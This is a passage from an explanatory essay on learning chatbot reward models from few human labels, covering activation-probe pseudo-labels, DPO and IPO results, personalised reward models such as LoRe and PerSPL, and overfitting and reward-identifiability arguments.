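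They tested the probe on three datasets. People made the choices in HH-RLHF, while GPT-4 ranked the replies in Nectar and UltraFeedback. The table compares probes with language models that judge the same pairs, and with a classifier made by fine-tuning part of the language model on the same 500 labels. Qwen, Llama and Gemma are open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google, and B stands for billions of parameters.

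| Labeller | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Probe on Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5% | 79.0% | 60.2% |
| Probe on Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 77.7% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuned classifier, Qwen 3 0.6B | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B as judge | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B as judge | 48.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B as judge | 48.7% | 66.7% | 54.4% |
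| Gemma 3 4B as judge | 51.2% | 85.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B as judge | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

The smallest judges did no better than chance, although probes could extract a preference from small models' activations. Larger judges did better than the probes on Nectar and UltraFeedback, which isn't surprising because another language model produced those labels. On the human choices in HH-RLHF, no judge did meaningfully better than chance. Galatolo and Beloucif report results from automatically tuning the judges' instructions for two models, and it helped neither.

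They also checked whether the language models had memorised the datasets. A probe on Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar, still reached 78.3 per cent.

On HH-RLHF, they point out that human annotators agree with each other only about 63 per cent of the time, and conclude that the probe is close to the maximum possible accuracy. I think the maximum is higher. If everyone shared one preference and each person independently mislabelled a quarter of the pairs, two people would agree about 63 per cent of the time, but a perfect predictor of the shared preference would match each of them 75 per cent of the time.

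### How many human labels the probe replaces

The probe's labels are a means to an end, which is a better chatbot. Galatolo and Beloucif trained chatbots on them in several ways. The most common is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred reply, relative to the rejected one:

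g = log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the reply marked as better and y⁻ is the other. π(y) is the probability that the chatbot writes reply y, and π₀(y) is the same probability for a copy frozen before this training. DPO then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to g and minimises −log σ(βg), where β is a constant.

The fairest test compared two chatbots using the same 500 human labels from HH-RLHF. One chatbot was trained directly on those labels, and the other on the 50,000 labels from the probe, which was trained on the same 500. A language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged their replies to 500 prompts. Galatolo and Beloucif then gave the first chatbot more human labels but kept the probe at 500. The table shows the second chatbot's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

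| Model | 500 human labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18.4 | +6.0 | −21.0 | −21.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.4 | −6.4 | −26.4 | −39.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11.0 | +6.0 | −17.6 | −35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.4 | +6.0 | −13.0 | −32.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −2.8 | +2.2 | −32.2 | −46.8 |

With equal budgets, the probe beat human labels on four of the five models. Each margin is uncertain by seven or eight points either way, so only the leads on Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B are clear. Galatolo and Beloucif say human labels overtake the probe between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. That holds for four models, but on Gemma the probe was already behind at 1,000. Under DPO on this dataset, the method therefore saves at most four fifths of the labels and probably less. They mention "100× fewer annotations" in their conclusion, but the probe lost to 50,000 human labels under DPO on all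 five models.

Some arithmetic shows why so many pseudo-labels can be worth so few human ones. Count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. If 60 per cent are correct, the average label is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal one fifth as strong needs 25 times as many labels. In general, N labels with accuracy p carry about as much signal as this many clean ones:

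N(2p − 1)²

By this estimate, 50,000 labels at 60 per cent accuracy are equivalent to 2,000 clean labels. At 77 per cent, roughly the probe's accuracy on Nectar, they would be equivalent to about 14,600. These figures are only an illustration, because they assume that labelling errors are independent. The 14,600 figure falls inside the crossover range, but that could be a coincidence, since the human labels in HH-RLHF are not clean either.

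The probe's errors are systematic because it applies the same formula to every reply. If it overvalues something, it does so throughout the pool, and using it to label more pairs repeats the mistake. All its information about people's preferences comes from the 500 labels and from whatever the language model had already learned. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, its mistakes were concentrated in pairs whose replies were similar in length. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that these are the most subjective pairs. Another possibility is that the probe relied heavily on length to judge the other pairs. Keeping only high-confidence labels barely improved accuracy, as one would expect if many of the wrong labels were also high-confidence.

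*Label smoothing* makes DPO less trusting. It treats every label as wrong with a probability ε:

−(1 − ε) log σ(βg) − ε log σ(−βg)

The chatbot then does best by giving the marked winner a probability of 1 − ε instead of one ever closer to 1. Galatolo and Beloucif compared probe labels with the full set of human labels on Qwen 3 0.6B at several values of ε.

| Smoothing (ε) | Probe labels win | Tie | Human labels win |
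|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 63.0% |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 24.4% | 57.2% |
| 0.25 | 25.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| 0.4 | 24.6% | 42.6% | 32.8% |

With smoothing, the probe-labelled model lost half as often. The best overall smoothing setting, 0.4, is close to the probe's real error rate on this model, 42 per cent. But most of the improvement came from ties, and the human-labelled model still wins more often. A smoothed model changes less during training, so smoothing may have prevented damage more than it recovered preferences. Smoothing can't correct a systematic mistake, because it reduces trust in every label equally.

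### Does IPO tolerate wrong labels?

Galatolo and Beloucif found a different method, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), the most robust to the probe's errors. IPO uses the same gap g as DPO but aims for a fixed size:

(g − 1/(2β))²

They used β = 0.1, which makes IPO's target for the gap 5. Under DPO, a chatbot that memorises a wrong label can keep reducing its loss by widening the gap. Under IPO, widening the gap past the target increases the loss, so a wrong label should do limited harm.

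On HH-RLHF, IPO with probe labels sometimes beat IPO with all 50,000 human labels. On Qwen 3 14B, the version trained on probe labels won 84.6 per cent of the comparisons and lost 14.0 per cent. IPO's tolerance of noise could explain how labels that are about 60 per cent accurate might do almost as well as the human labels, but not how they did so much better.

The results are stranger when compared with random labels. Each entry below lists wins, then losses, for IPO with probe labels against IPO with labels assigned by coin toss.

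| Model | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 88.4 – 9.4 | 7.6 – 84.8 | 12.6 – 79.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.8 – 57.2 | 16.8 – 69.0 | 14.0 – 77.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.2 – 53.8 | 8.6 – 85.8 | 1.8 – 91.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4 – 36.4 | 12.2 – 69.4 | 5.2 – 80.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 43.4 – 27.6 | 16.4 – 50.2 | 29.0 – 45.6 |

On UltraFeedback and on Nectar, the dataset where the probe was most accurate, the probe labels did worse than random labels in all ten cases.

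A likely explanation is that IPO with these settings damaged many of the models. Random labels pull the gap towards 5 as often as towards −5, so they leave a model close to where it started. Accurate labels all pull the same way, so they would do the most damage. The results for Llama 3.2 1B on Nectar fit this explanation, since the probe-labelled model beat the one trained on the original labels by 72.6 to 0.8 but lost to the one trained on random labels. On HH-RLHF, the two models that lost to random labels also lost to the models they were trained from. Qwen 3 14B on HH-RLHF is an exception, because there the probe labels beat everything.

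Results from other training methods are better evidence that the probe's labels are informative. With DPO, the probe's labels beat random labels in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. With KTO, which learns from replies individually marked good or bad, they beat random labels in all 15. On HH-RLHF, though, they never beat random labels by more than seven points with DPO.

The reported figures usually add ties to wins, so they need to be read carefully. For Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, IPO with probe labels scores 74.0 per cent against the original labels, but 73.0 points of that are ties. The model trained on probe labels won only 1 per cent of the comparisons and lost 26 per cent. A tie can also mean that both models did badly. In the IPO comparison for Gemma on HH-RLHF, 73 per cent of the results were ties and at least one of the models sometimes produced degenerate text. The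 same happened repeatedly with Qwen 3 0.6B, and Galatolo and Beloucif warn that the method is unreliable below a billion parameters.

Nearly all these results also depend on the judge. Galatolo and Beloucif designed the probe for people whose preferences language models judge badly, and they acknowledge the tension in using a language model to evaluate it. The problem is worst on HH-RLHF, where Qwen 3 14B, a newer model of the same size and family as the judge, matched people's choices only 47.2 per cent of the time.

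They therefore asked four people to compare 250 pairs of replies, spread over six contests. They say that the people and the judge preferred the same side in all six, but their results show opposite preferences in two. For Llama 3.2 3B with IPO, the people preferred probe labels to the original labels by 76.2 to 19.0, while the judge preferred the originals by 44.8 to 34.4. The people also preferred probe labels to random ones, while the judge preferred the random ones. In a third contest, between probe and random labels under DPO, the people split evenly. The human results are rough because each contest had only about 42 pairs on average, but they give little reason to trust the judge on IPO.

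### Preferences that alignment training may weaken

The case for using activations is strongest for people whose tastes differ from those that developers usually train for. Galatolo and Beloucif examined this with PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, grouping the conversations by each person's location and age. In a model that had only learned to predict text, the average activations for preferred and rejected replies were clearly different. In the version trained to follow instructions and please users, the difference was much smaller or absent. On the standard datasets, the same kind of training increased the difference by up to 40 per cent.

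They conclude that aligned models are unfit to judge for people with other preferences. This is plausible, but a smaller distance between averages doesn't prove that the information is lost. On the standard datasets, alignment training moved the averages apart, while the probe's accuracy mostly changed by less than three points. Comparing the probe's accuracy on PRISM before and after alignment would be a more direct test.

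They also tried the full method on one group in PRISM, people aged 18 to 24 in Africa. A probe trained on 500 of the group's labels labelled about 27,000 pairs from the whole dataset, and a chatbot was trained on the results. The comparison chatbot was trained on all of the group's own labels. A language model might misjudge what this group prefers, so they instead measured how similar each chatbot's replies were to replies the group had preferred. The chatbot trained on the probe's labels came closer in six of eight set-ups, and the largest gain was 29 per cent, with IPO on Gemma. But similarity to a preferred reply is weak evidence of preference, as replies A and B to the train question show.

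### Using human labels to measure the bias

A developer can estimate systematic errors by running the labeller on pairs that people have already judged. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, build this check into training. At each step, they combine three estimates of how the model should change:

a · g(people) + b · g(pool) + (1 − a − b) · g(check)

The first estimate comes from the human labels, the second from pseudo-labels on the pool, and the third from pseudo-labels on the pairs that people judged. If B is the bias that the pseudo-labels introduce, the combination has a bias of (1 − a)B. Setting a to 1 removes the bias completely, but the random error then has a floor that depends on n, the number of human labels, and no amount of unlabelled data can lower it. For a very large pool, the best compromise is

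a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here S measures the variation in the human labels' estimates that the pseudo-labels can't account for. If B² equals S/n, the best value is one half. With four times as many human labels, it rises to 0.8, so the method relies more on human labels when there are more of them. Frankel and colleagues estimate these quantities during training and report better results than earlier methods that remove the bias completely.

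The same check would work for the activation probe, but not on the 500 pairs used to train it. A probe fits its training pairs better than new ones, so testing it on them would make its bias look too small. The developer would have to hold out some of the 500 labels for the check, leaving fewer to train the probe on.

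## Filling one person's gaps from other people's judgements

A developer can't train a 500-label probe on the judgements of the woman with the train question, because she has given only two. Other passengers may have judged the pairs she skipped, and the developer can use their answers in two ways. The developer can find people who rank replies as she does and copy their rankings into her gaps, or assume that everyone's preferences combine the same few scales in different proportions and estimate only her proportions.

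### Finding people who rank alike

Suppose three other passengers have ranked all five replies.

| Passenger | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Commuter | C, A, B, E, D |
| Student | A, C, B, E, D |
| Tourist | E, A, C, B, D |

*Kendall's tau distance* is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. The commuter and the student disagree only about the order of A and C, so their distance is 1. The student and the tourist disagree about whether E beats A, B and C, so their distance is 3. The commuter and the tourist disagree about all four pairs, so their distance is 4. Dividing by the number of pairs, L(L − 1)/2 for L items, gives a figure between 0 and 1. Five replies make ten pairs, so the distances become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. A clustering method set to form two groups would put the commuter with the student.

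The basic count has no rule for ties. Allen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees (Student Abstract)*, add half a point when one ranking ties a pair and the other doesn't, but leave open what the right weight is. A pair that somebody never judged should drop out of the count, because it is not a tie.

The woman's two judgements, A over B and C over D, agree with all three rankings, so her distance from everybody is zero and she could join either group. Now she says she prefers A to E. The commuter and the student agree with her and the tourist doesn't, so she joins their group, and the method fills her gaps with B over E and C over E.

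Both could be wrong. If a point of strike information is worth 1.1 points of brevity to her, her full order is A, E, C, B, D. This order disagrees with the tourist's ranking on one pair, the student's on two and the commuter's on three. When she corrects the method on B and E, she has one disagreement with each of the three. She moves to the tourist's group only after she corrects it on C and E. By then she has judged five of the ten pairs herself.

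*Supervised clustering of label ranking data using label preference information* (Grbovic, Djuric and colleagues, 2013) presents methods for predicting the rankings of people who have given no judgements. The methods look for groups whose members resemble each other both in features, such as age, and in rankings. A company could then print one catalogue per group. A new customer is assigned to a group by features alone and given its central ranking, the one that represents the members. With three groups and five products, only three of the 120 possible rankings can be predicted. Grouping by features first assumes, in the paper's example, that all women aged 20 to 25 have similar tastes. The paper's two main methods, which adjust the groups and the rankings together, did better than simpler ones. The one built on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings,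 performed best when many preferences were missing.

Copying preferences from a group depends on the assumption that people who agree about some attributes should also agree about the others, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2011) state in *Collaborative Approaches to Complementing Qualitative Preferences of Agents for Effective Service Selection*. Their software chooses online services for users, and it recommends too many if it treats a missing preference as indifference, so they fill the gap from similar users. They concede that this works badly when preferences are only partly similar, and that clustering ignores the differences between members of the nearest group. Both problems affect the woman, who agrees with the student about A and E but not about B and E.

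### Mixing a few shared scales

The four passengers differ in only one respect, the value of a point of strike information in points of brevity. It is 0.4 for the commuter, say, 0.7 for the student and 2 for the tourist. Anyone's scores can then come from two shared scales:

score = 1 × brevity + r × strike information

For the student, r = 0.7 gives A 10.5, B 8, C 10, D 0 and E 7, which produces the ranking in the table. The woman's preference for A over B already put her r above 0.2, and her preference for A over E puts it below 1.4. Her preference for E over B then raises the lower bound on r to 0.8. This settles every pair except C and E, whose order depends on whether r is above 1. With the group method, the same answers still wouldn't be enough to choose between the three passengers.

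In general, let P be a table of scores with a row for each of N people and a column for each of M cases. The *low-rank* assumption is that

P = WR

where R holds B shared scales, each with a score for every case, and W holds B weights for every person. A table for 1,000 people and 10,000 replies has ten million entries. With five scales, W and R have 55,000 between them, and a new person adds five.

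This approach comes from recommender systems, where the known entries are usually ratings. *Preference Completion from Partial Rankings* (Gunasekar, Koyejo and Ghosh, 2016) argues that matching the ratings exactly is a mistake, because one person may use only four and five stars while another uses all five. Its method alternates between fitting a table to the current scores, with a penalty that favours tables built from few scales, and replacing each person's scores with those nearest to the table's that keep that person's order. It therefore accepts any consistent partial ranking, including a handful of comparisons. But it uses no features of the items, so it can't score a reply that nobody in the data has judged.

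### LoRe and its rivals

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) removes that limit by making each shared scale a weighted sum of the numbers in the reply's embedding. A pre-trained reward model produces this embedding of 4,096 numbers from the prompt and reply. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit the scales together with each *seen* user's weights on them. For a new user, the scales stay fixed and only the user's weights on them change.

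With five scales, all users share the same 20,480 numbers. A new user needs five weights, and because LoRe makes them add up to 1, only four are free. A separate reward model of the same kind for that user would need 4,096 numbers. Bose and colleagues chose the number of scales by testing values from 2 to 50 on held-out data.

On simulated users from the PersonalLLM dataset, LoRe predicted 93.3 per cent of new users' choices after nine examples each, compared with 86.4 per cent for a single model fitted to everyone. This test suits LoRe because each simulated user was a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. Results for real people depend on who ran the experiment. The table gives accuracy over all users on PRISM and on Reddit TLDR, where 40 annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts.

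| Experiment by | PRISM, single model | PRISM, LoRe | Reddit, single model | Reddit, LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 62.5% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any* | 64.4% | 63.0% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| *PerSPL* | not tested | not tested | 63.8% | 66.8% |

On PRISM, LoRe led by 8.5 points, but it trailed by 1.4 when a rival team repeated the comparison. Cai and colleagues tested five earlier personalised designs on PRISM, and none beat the single model. One was variational preference learning, which infers a hidden description of each user from a few choices. Another was SynthesizeMe, which has a language model guess the reasons for those choices and write a persona, according to *P-GenRM* (2026). PRISM has about six conversations per person, which may be too few to learn from.

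Cai and colleagues blame LoRe's result on fitting each user's weights from scratch. Their own method, meta reward modelling (MRM), learns starting weights that need only one small adjustment to give good predictions for most users. Although MRM is designed around individual differences, it beat the single model by only 0.9 points on PRISM (65.3 per cent) and 1.8 points on Reddit (69.6 per cent).

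### PerSPL and scores that don't compare across prompts

*PerSPL* combines shared scales with the self-training loop of the previous section. It starts from LoRe's design and adds a pool of replies without labels or users' names. Each prompt in the pool has only one reply, so the method has to predict whether a given user would like that reply.

A reward model trained on comparisons can't directly label individual replies as good or bad. Suppose it scores the preferred and rejected replies to one prompt 101 and 100, and those to another prompt 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any cut-off between 1 and 100 marks both replies to the first prompt as good and both replies to the second as bad. If each preferred reply is compared with each rejected one, three of the four comparisons are right, and the fourth is wrong because 1 is less than 100. Training on comparisons within each prompt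 can't correct this, because adding a constant to both scores for a prompt doesn't change the predicted probability that one reply is preferred to the other.

PerSPL's remedy is *centring*, a penalty on the average score of each labelled pair:

((s(preferred) + s(rejected)) / 2)²

The penalty is 10,100 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. If both pairs are centred exactly on zero, each prompt's scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and all four comparisons are right. In training the penalty has a weight of only 0.01, so it pulls the averages towards zero without forcing them to reach it.

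Centring removes differences in average quality between prompts. If one prompt had two excellent replies and another had two terrible ones, centring would still give both pairs the same average score. A high score therefore means that a reply is better than the usual alternative for its prompt, not necessarily that it is good.

PerSPL then calibrates the scores separately for each user. It takes the scores of the replies in that user's labelled pairs, marks preferred replies 1 and rejected ones 0, and fits the closest curve that never falls as the score rises. Suppose a user's three pairs score (0.9, −0.8), (0.4, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.2), with the preferred reply first. In the third pair, the model scores the rejected reply higher. The curve is 0 at −0.8 and −0.3, one half at −0.1 and 0.2, and 1 at 0.4 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, a pool reply that scores 0.6 becomes a good example for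 this user, one that scores −0.5 becomes a bad example, and PerSPL abstains on one that scores 0.1.

Training then continues as in the ordinary loop. *PerSPL* reports the following accuracies, for seen users first and new users second.

| Dataset | Labels per user | Single model | LoRe | MRM | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 45 / 9 | 88.8 / 89.0 | 94.6 / 94.0 | 91.6 / 92.0 | 95.7 / 95.5 |
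| HelpSteer2 (simulated users) | 50 / 10 | 63.0 / 63.2 | 69.6 / 70.1 | 70.7 / 70.9 | 71.6 / 71.2 |
| Reddit TLDR (real users) | 100 / 50 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 65.3 / 68.4 | 70.0 / 69.8 | 70.7 / 70.1 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 25 / 12 | 80.3 / 78.1 | 81.3 / 78.4 | 80.7 / 77.2 | 83.0 / 81.0 |

Chatbot Arena is the most relevant test, because real people chose between replies to their own questions. PerSPL beats LoRe there by 1.7 points for seen users and 2.7 for new ones. The reported intervals, 0.1 to 3.5 and 1.1 to 4.3, exclude zero, but they cover only the variation between five random splits of the same 38 people. The overall lead of 2.2 points amounts to about a dozen of the test's 571 comparisons.

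### What the unlabelled pool contributes

*PerSPL* also reports *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time. These are again accuracies for seen and new users.

| Version | HelpSteer2 | Reddit TLDR, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9 / 71.1 | 69.5 / 69.7 |
| With centring | 70.9 / 71.0 | 69.4 / 69.5 |
| With the pool but no centring | 66.5 / 69.7 | 63.7 / 68.6 |
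| With both | 71.6 / 71.2 | 70.7 / 70.1 |

Without centring, the pool made results noticeably worse, as the example of 101 and 1 would suggest. With centring, it improved results for seen users by 0.5 to 1.8 points across the four settings tested. For new users, the gain was between 0 and 0.6 points, and only one of the four intervals excluded zero.

The version of PerSPL with only human labels already beats LoRe, which has the same design and uses the same labels. On Reddit, this version leads LoRe by 4.2 points among seen users, compared with 5.4 for the full PerSPL. Those 4.2 points must come from differences in how the two methods were trained, not from the pool. Chatbot Arena has no such ablation, so the pool's share of the lead there is unknown.

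Abstention also makes little difference. On HelpSteer2, raising the threshold from 0.5, which effectively turns abstention off, to 0.9 changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. This may be because the calibration curve uses the model's training comparisons and so probably overstates certainty.

The researchers returned to PersonalLLM to test pools that differed from the labelled replies, and reversed a fifth of the labels to make the task harder. Six language models had written the labelled replies. A pool written by the same six added 3.2 points to the 81.5 per cent reached without a pool. The gain fell to 2.1 points when two other models had written half the pool, and to 0.7 when they had written all of it. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the pool's resemblance to the labelled replies.

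In another test, PerSPL's lead over MRM grew as more labels were reversed, reaching 6.7 points with half reversed. Labels carry no information when half are reversed, so that lead can only mean that the noise harmed PerSPL less than it harmed MRM.

### When the majority's preferences fill a minority's gaps

Suppose 60 out of 100 passengers rank three replies C, B, E and the other 40 rank them E, B, C. Every pair splits 60 to 40, so a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the answers ranks the replies C, B, E. A chatbot that always sends the highest-scoring reply then sends C to everyone. The model's accuracy is 60 per cent, which could be mistaken for moderate accuracy for everybody, but it predicts every choice correctly for 60 people and none for the other 40. Collecting answers from a million passengers in the same proportions would not change the ranking or the accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware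 Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes this as a collapse into a generic reward.

Pooling can even produce an order that nobody holds. If the 60 rank all five replies like the commuter and the 40 rank them like the tourist, the fitted order is C, A, E, B, D. It puts E above B, although 60 people prefer B, because the 40 rank E above both A and C, and nobody ranks B above either.

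Personalised methods can avoid this only if a person's own answers outweigh the starting assumption that she is like most people. A simple calculation shows how many answers that takes. Suppose there are two groups, a majority and a minority, and people answer in line with their own group 80 per cent of the time. Each answer that fits the minority multiplies the odds that she belongs to it by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each answer that fits the majority divides them by 4. Suppose also that the groups disagree on only one pair in five, so four out of five random questions reveal nothing about which group she belongs to.

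| Minority's share | Lead needed in minority answers | Average informative answers | Average random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 10% | 2 | 3.3 | 17 |
| 2% | 3 | 5 | 25 |

The last two columns give the average number of labels needed before her own group first becomes the more likely one. New users gave 12 labels in the Chatbot Arena test and about four in LoRe's PRISM test. Even 12 would often be too few for someone in a 10 per cent minority. Asking only about pairs on which the groups disagree would cut the number needed by four fifths.

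These figures are illustrative, and none of the experiments above measured how often a method puts somebody in the wrong group. The closest evidence comes from *PerSPL*, which varied the number of labels per new user in a test on simulated HelpSteer2 users. Going from 10 to 50 labels raised its accuracy only from 65.5 to 66.0 per cent, and MRM didn't improve at all. An average over all users can't show whether the extra labels helped a few who had been put in the wrong group. *PerSPL* acknowledges that keeping only confident pseudo-labels may favour easy cases, and that it did not measure the pseudo-labels' accuracy for separate subgroups.

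Cai and colleagues report results for the users whose choices each method predicted least accurately. On PRISM, MRM predicted 37.9 per cent of choices correctly for the bottom tenth of users, which is below chance. But luck could produce a similar figure. If MRM had 65 per cent accuracy for every user, and each user had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37 per cent. So the result doesn't show that MRM tends to predict the opposite of what these users prefer.

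To help such users, MRM gives more weight in training to people whose preferences it predicts badly. This raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new users from 37.2 to 37.9 per cent, a change smaller than the usual variation between runs. Concentrating on only the hardest tenth in each batch, instead of the hardest half, lowered overall accuracy and didn't help the hardest users. Extra weight helps the model learn unusual tastes, but some people are hard to predict because they answer carelessly, and giving their answers more weight teaches the model noise.

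*PAFO* (2026) treats a model trained on everyone's comparisons as the majority's model, then trains it further on a minority's comparisons alone. This requires knowing who belongs to the minority and having enough of their judgements.

Some people belong to no group in the data. For example, a father reading the chatbot's replies aloud to pass the time on a platform might prefer the five paragraphs of reply D to the single line of reply C. D scores zero for both brevity and strike information, and LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so no mixture of those two scales can rank D above C. More labels from him won't help while the scales stay fixed. A cautious system could detect that no weights fit his answers and leave his gaps unfilled. PerSPL abstains only while labelling the pool, and its finished reward model still scores every reply for him.

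## Preventing and detecting overfitting

Armstrong's warning that a rule can fit every judgement and still be useless also applies to the train replies. A programmer could give replies A and C, which the woman preferred, a score of 1 and every other text a score of 0. This lookup table matches both of her judgements, but it rates an accurate reply about tomorrow's buses no higher than an insult.

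A function *overfits* when it matches peculiarities of the judgements it was fitted to and misses the pattern they share. A lookup table of those judgements clearly does this. A reward model with thousands of weights can do it too, and its accuracy on the training judgements won't reveal the problem.

### Why a perfect fit shows so little

LoRe describes each reply with 4,096 numbers. A developer could give each number a weight and fit the weights to 500 comparisons from one person. Each comparison gives a list z, the preferred reply's numbers minus the rejected reply's. The weights w match that comparison if w · z is above zero.

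If the 500 lists are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a sum of multiples of the others, the developer can choose w so that w · z equals 1 for all of them. This means solving 500 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Reversing some of the labels changes some of the 1s to −1s, and the equations still have a solution. So a perfect fit exists for every possible labelling of the 500 pairs, including a random one.

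Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 where this freedom ends. Take N lists in d dimensions, and assume that they are in *general position*, which here means that any d of them (or all of them, if there are fewer) are linearly independent. The number of labellings that some set of weights can fit is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When N is no larger than d, this equals 2 to the power N, which is every labelling. With 4,096 weights, the share is still about 98 per cent at 8,000 comparisons. It is exactly half at 8,192 and about 1 per cent at 8,400. A perfect fit therefore becomes evidence of a real pattern only when there are about twice as many comparisons as weights.

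Loops are an exception. Since (A − B) + (B − C) = A − C, these three differences are not independent, and no weights can fit somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Loops cannot occur if no reply appears in more than one comparison.

The Bradley–Terry model also has no best finite set of weights if some weights rank every labelled pair correctly. Doubling those weights widens every score gap and makes the labels more probable, and doubling them again makes the labels more probable still. Training therefore keeps pushing the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1 until something stops it.

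### What each remedy assumes

*Regularisation* is a penalty or constraint that favours simpler or smoother functions over ones that merely fit the labels. The most common kind adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant, to the error that training minimises. This keeps the weights finite, but it also assumes that large weights are implausible, and what counts as large depends on the units.

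For example, suppose somebody prefers a reply that is one paragraph shorter than its rival and contains one more warning. Many pairs of weights on length and warnings would put the preferred reply exactly one point ahead. Penalising the sum of the squared weights selects the pair that gives each feature half the credit. If the developer records length in words, at 100 words to the paragraph, the same penalty gives length 99.99 per cent of the credit, because a tiny weight per word is enough to produce the one-point lead. Developers usually rescale the features to have equal spread, which assumes that typical differences in each feature matter about equally. Penalising the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares tends to set most of them to zero, which suits a person who cares about only a few of the features.

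A developer can also start with fewer features. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, had language models design a small set of features for tasks such as giving insulin to a simulated patient. They then learned the weights from 2,000 simulated preferences, which they generated from two different true reward functions. The learned functions ranked courses of treatment much as the true ones did, with rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.71, where 1 means the same order. With the simulator's raw readings as features, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.07.

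The gap probably isn't all due to overfitting, because the method also used the features to choose its questions. With the raw readings, it asked about many differences that had nothing to do with the objective. A short list of features also has to cover what the person cares about. It would fail the father who likes long replies to read aloud if nobody had thought of that when writing the list.

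Label propagation relies on smoothness, which assumes that the distances between cases reflect what matters to the person. *Early stopping* ends training when accuracy on a separate set of judgements stops improving. It assumes that the model learns shared patterns before the quirks of single pairs. Because the separate judgements determine when training stops, they can no longer serve as an independent test.

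An *ensemble* is a set of models trained from different starting values or on different samples of the labels. The developer averages their scores, or takes the lowest to be cautious. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If every annotator favoured long replies, every model would learn to favour them too, and the developer could mistake the models' agreement for a sign that their scores were accurate.

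### Why simplicity cannot choose on its own

It is tempting to replace these separate assumptions with one rule, which is to choose the simplest function that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that this rule is not enough when the evidence is behaviour. They explain what a person does with two parts. A reward function R describes what the person wants, and a planner p turns those wants into actions. The pair explains the person's behaviour π if

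p(R) = π

For any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π, since a planner can ignore R and output π. If a man pays more for a violin when the seller calls it handmade, his behaviour has at least four possible explanations.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| A good violin | Sensibly, except that the word "handmade" sways him |
| A bad violin | By picking what he wants least, with the same exception |
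| Nothing | By a fixed rule that gives a price for every situation |
| To pay exactly the prices he does pay | Perfectly |

All four explanations predict the same prices. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must be able to generate the man's behaviour, and the last two rows need little more than a program for that behaviour, so they are close to the shortest possible. The second row only adds two minus signs to the first, so it is about as long. These results hold for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.

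The first row, which most people would accept, is probably longer than the last two because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the first row is longer but don't prove it.

More observation wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of what the man would do in every situation. This differs from overfitting, where the fitted function predicts new choices badly. These four explanations all predict new choices perfectly, but they imply opposite conclusions about which violin an assistant should buy.

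Explicit labels avoid part of the problem. When an annotator marks A as better than B, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the mark is sincere apart from random errors. Mindermann and Armstrong call this kind of premise a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about wants or rationality that can't be inferred from observation. Once developers accept it, they can rule out the explanation that the man wants a bad violin. They can then use simplicity to help choose between functions that fit the labels, and test the choice on new labels.

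The theorem also matters when the labels contain a systematic error. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally good replies 60 per cent of the time. They may like length, or they may mistake it for effort. A reward model that rewards length is simpler than one that represents the mistake separately, and it predicts new labels just as well, so a penalty on complexity would favour keeping the bias. Only information from outside the choices, such as a meta-preference against being swayed by length, can provide evidence against rewarding length.

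### Choosing what to hold out

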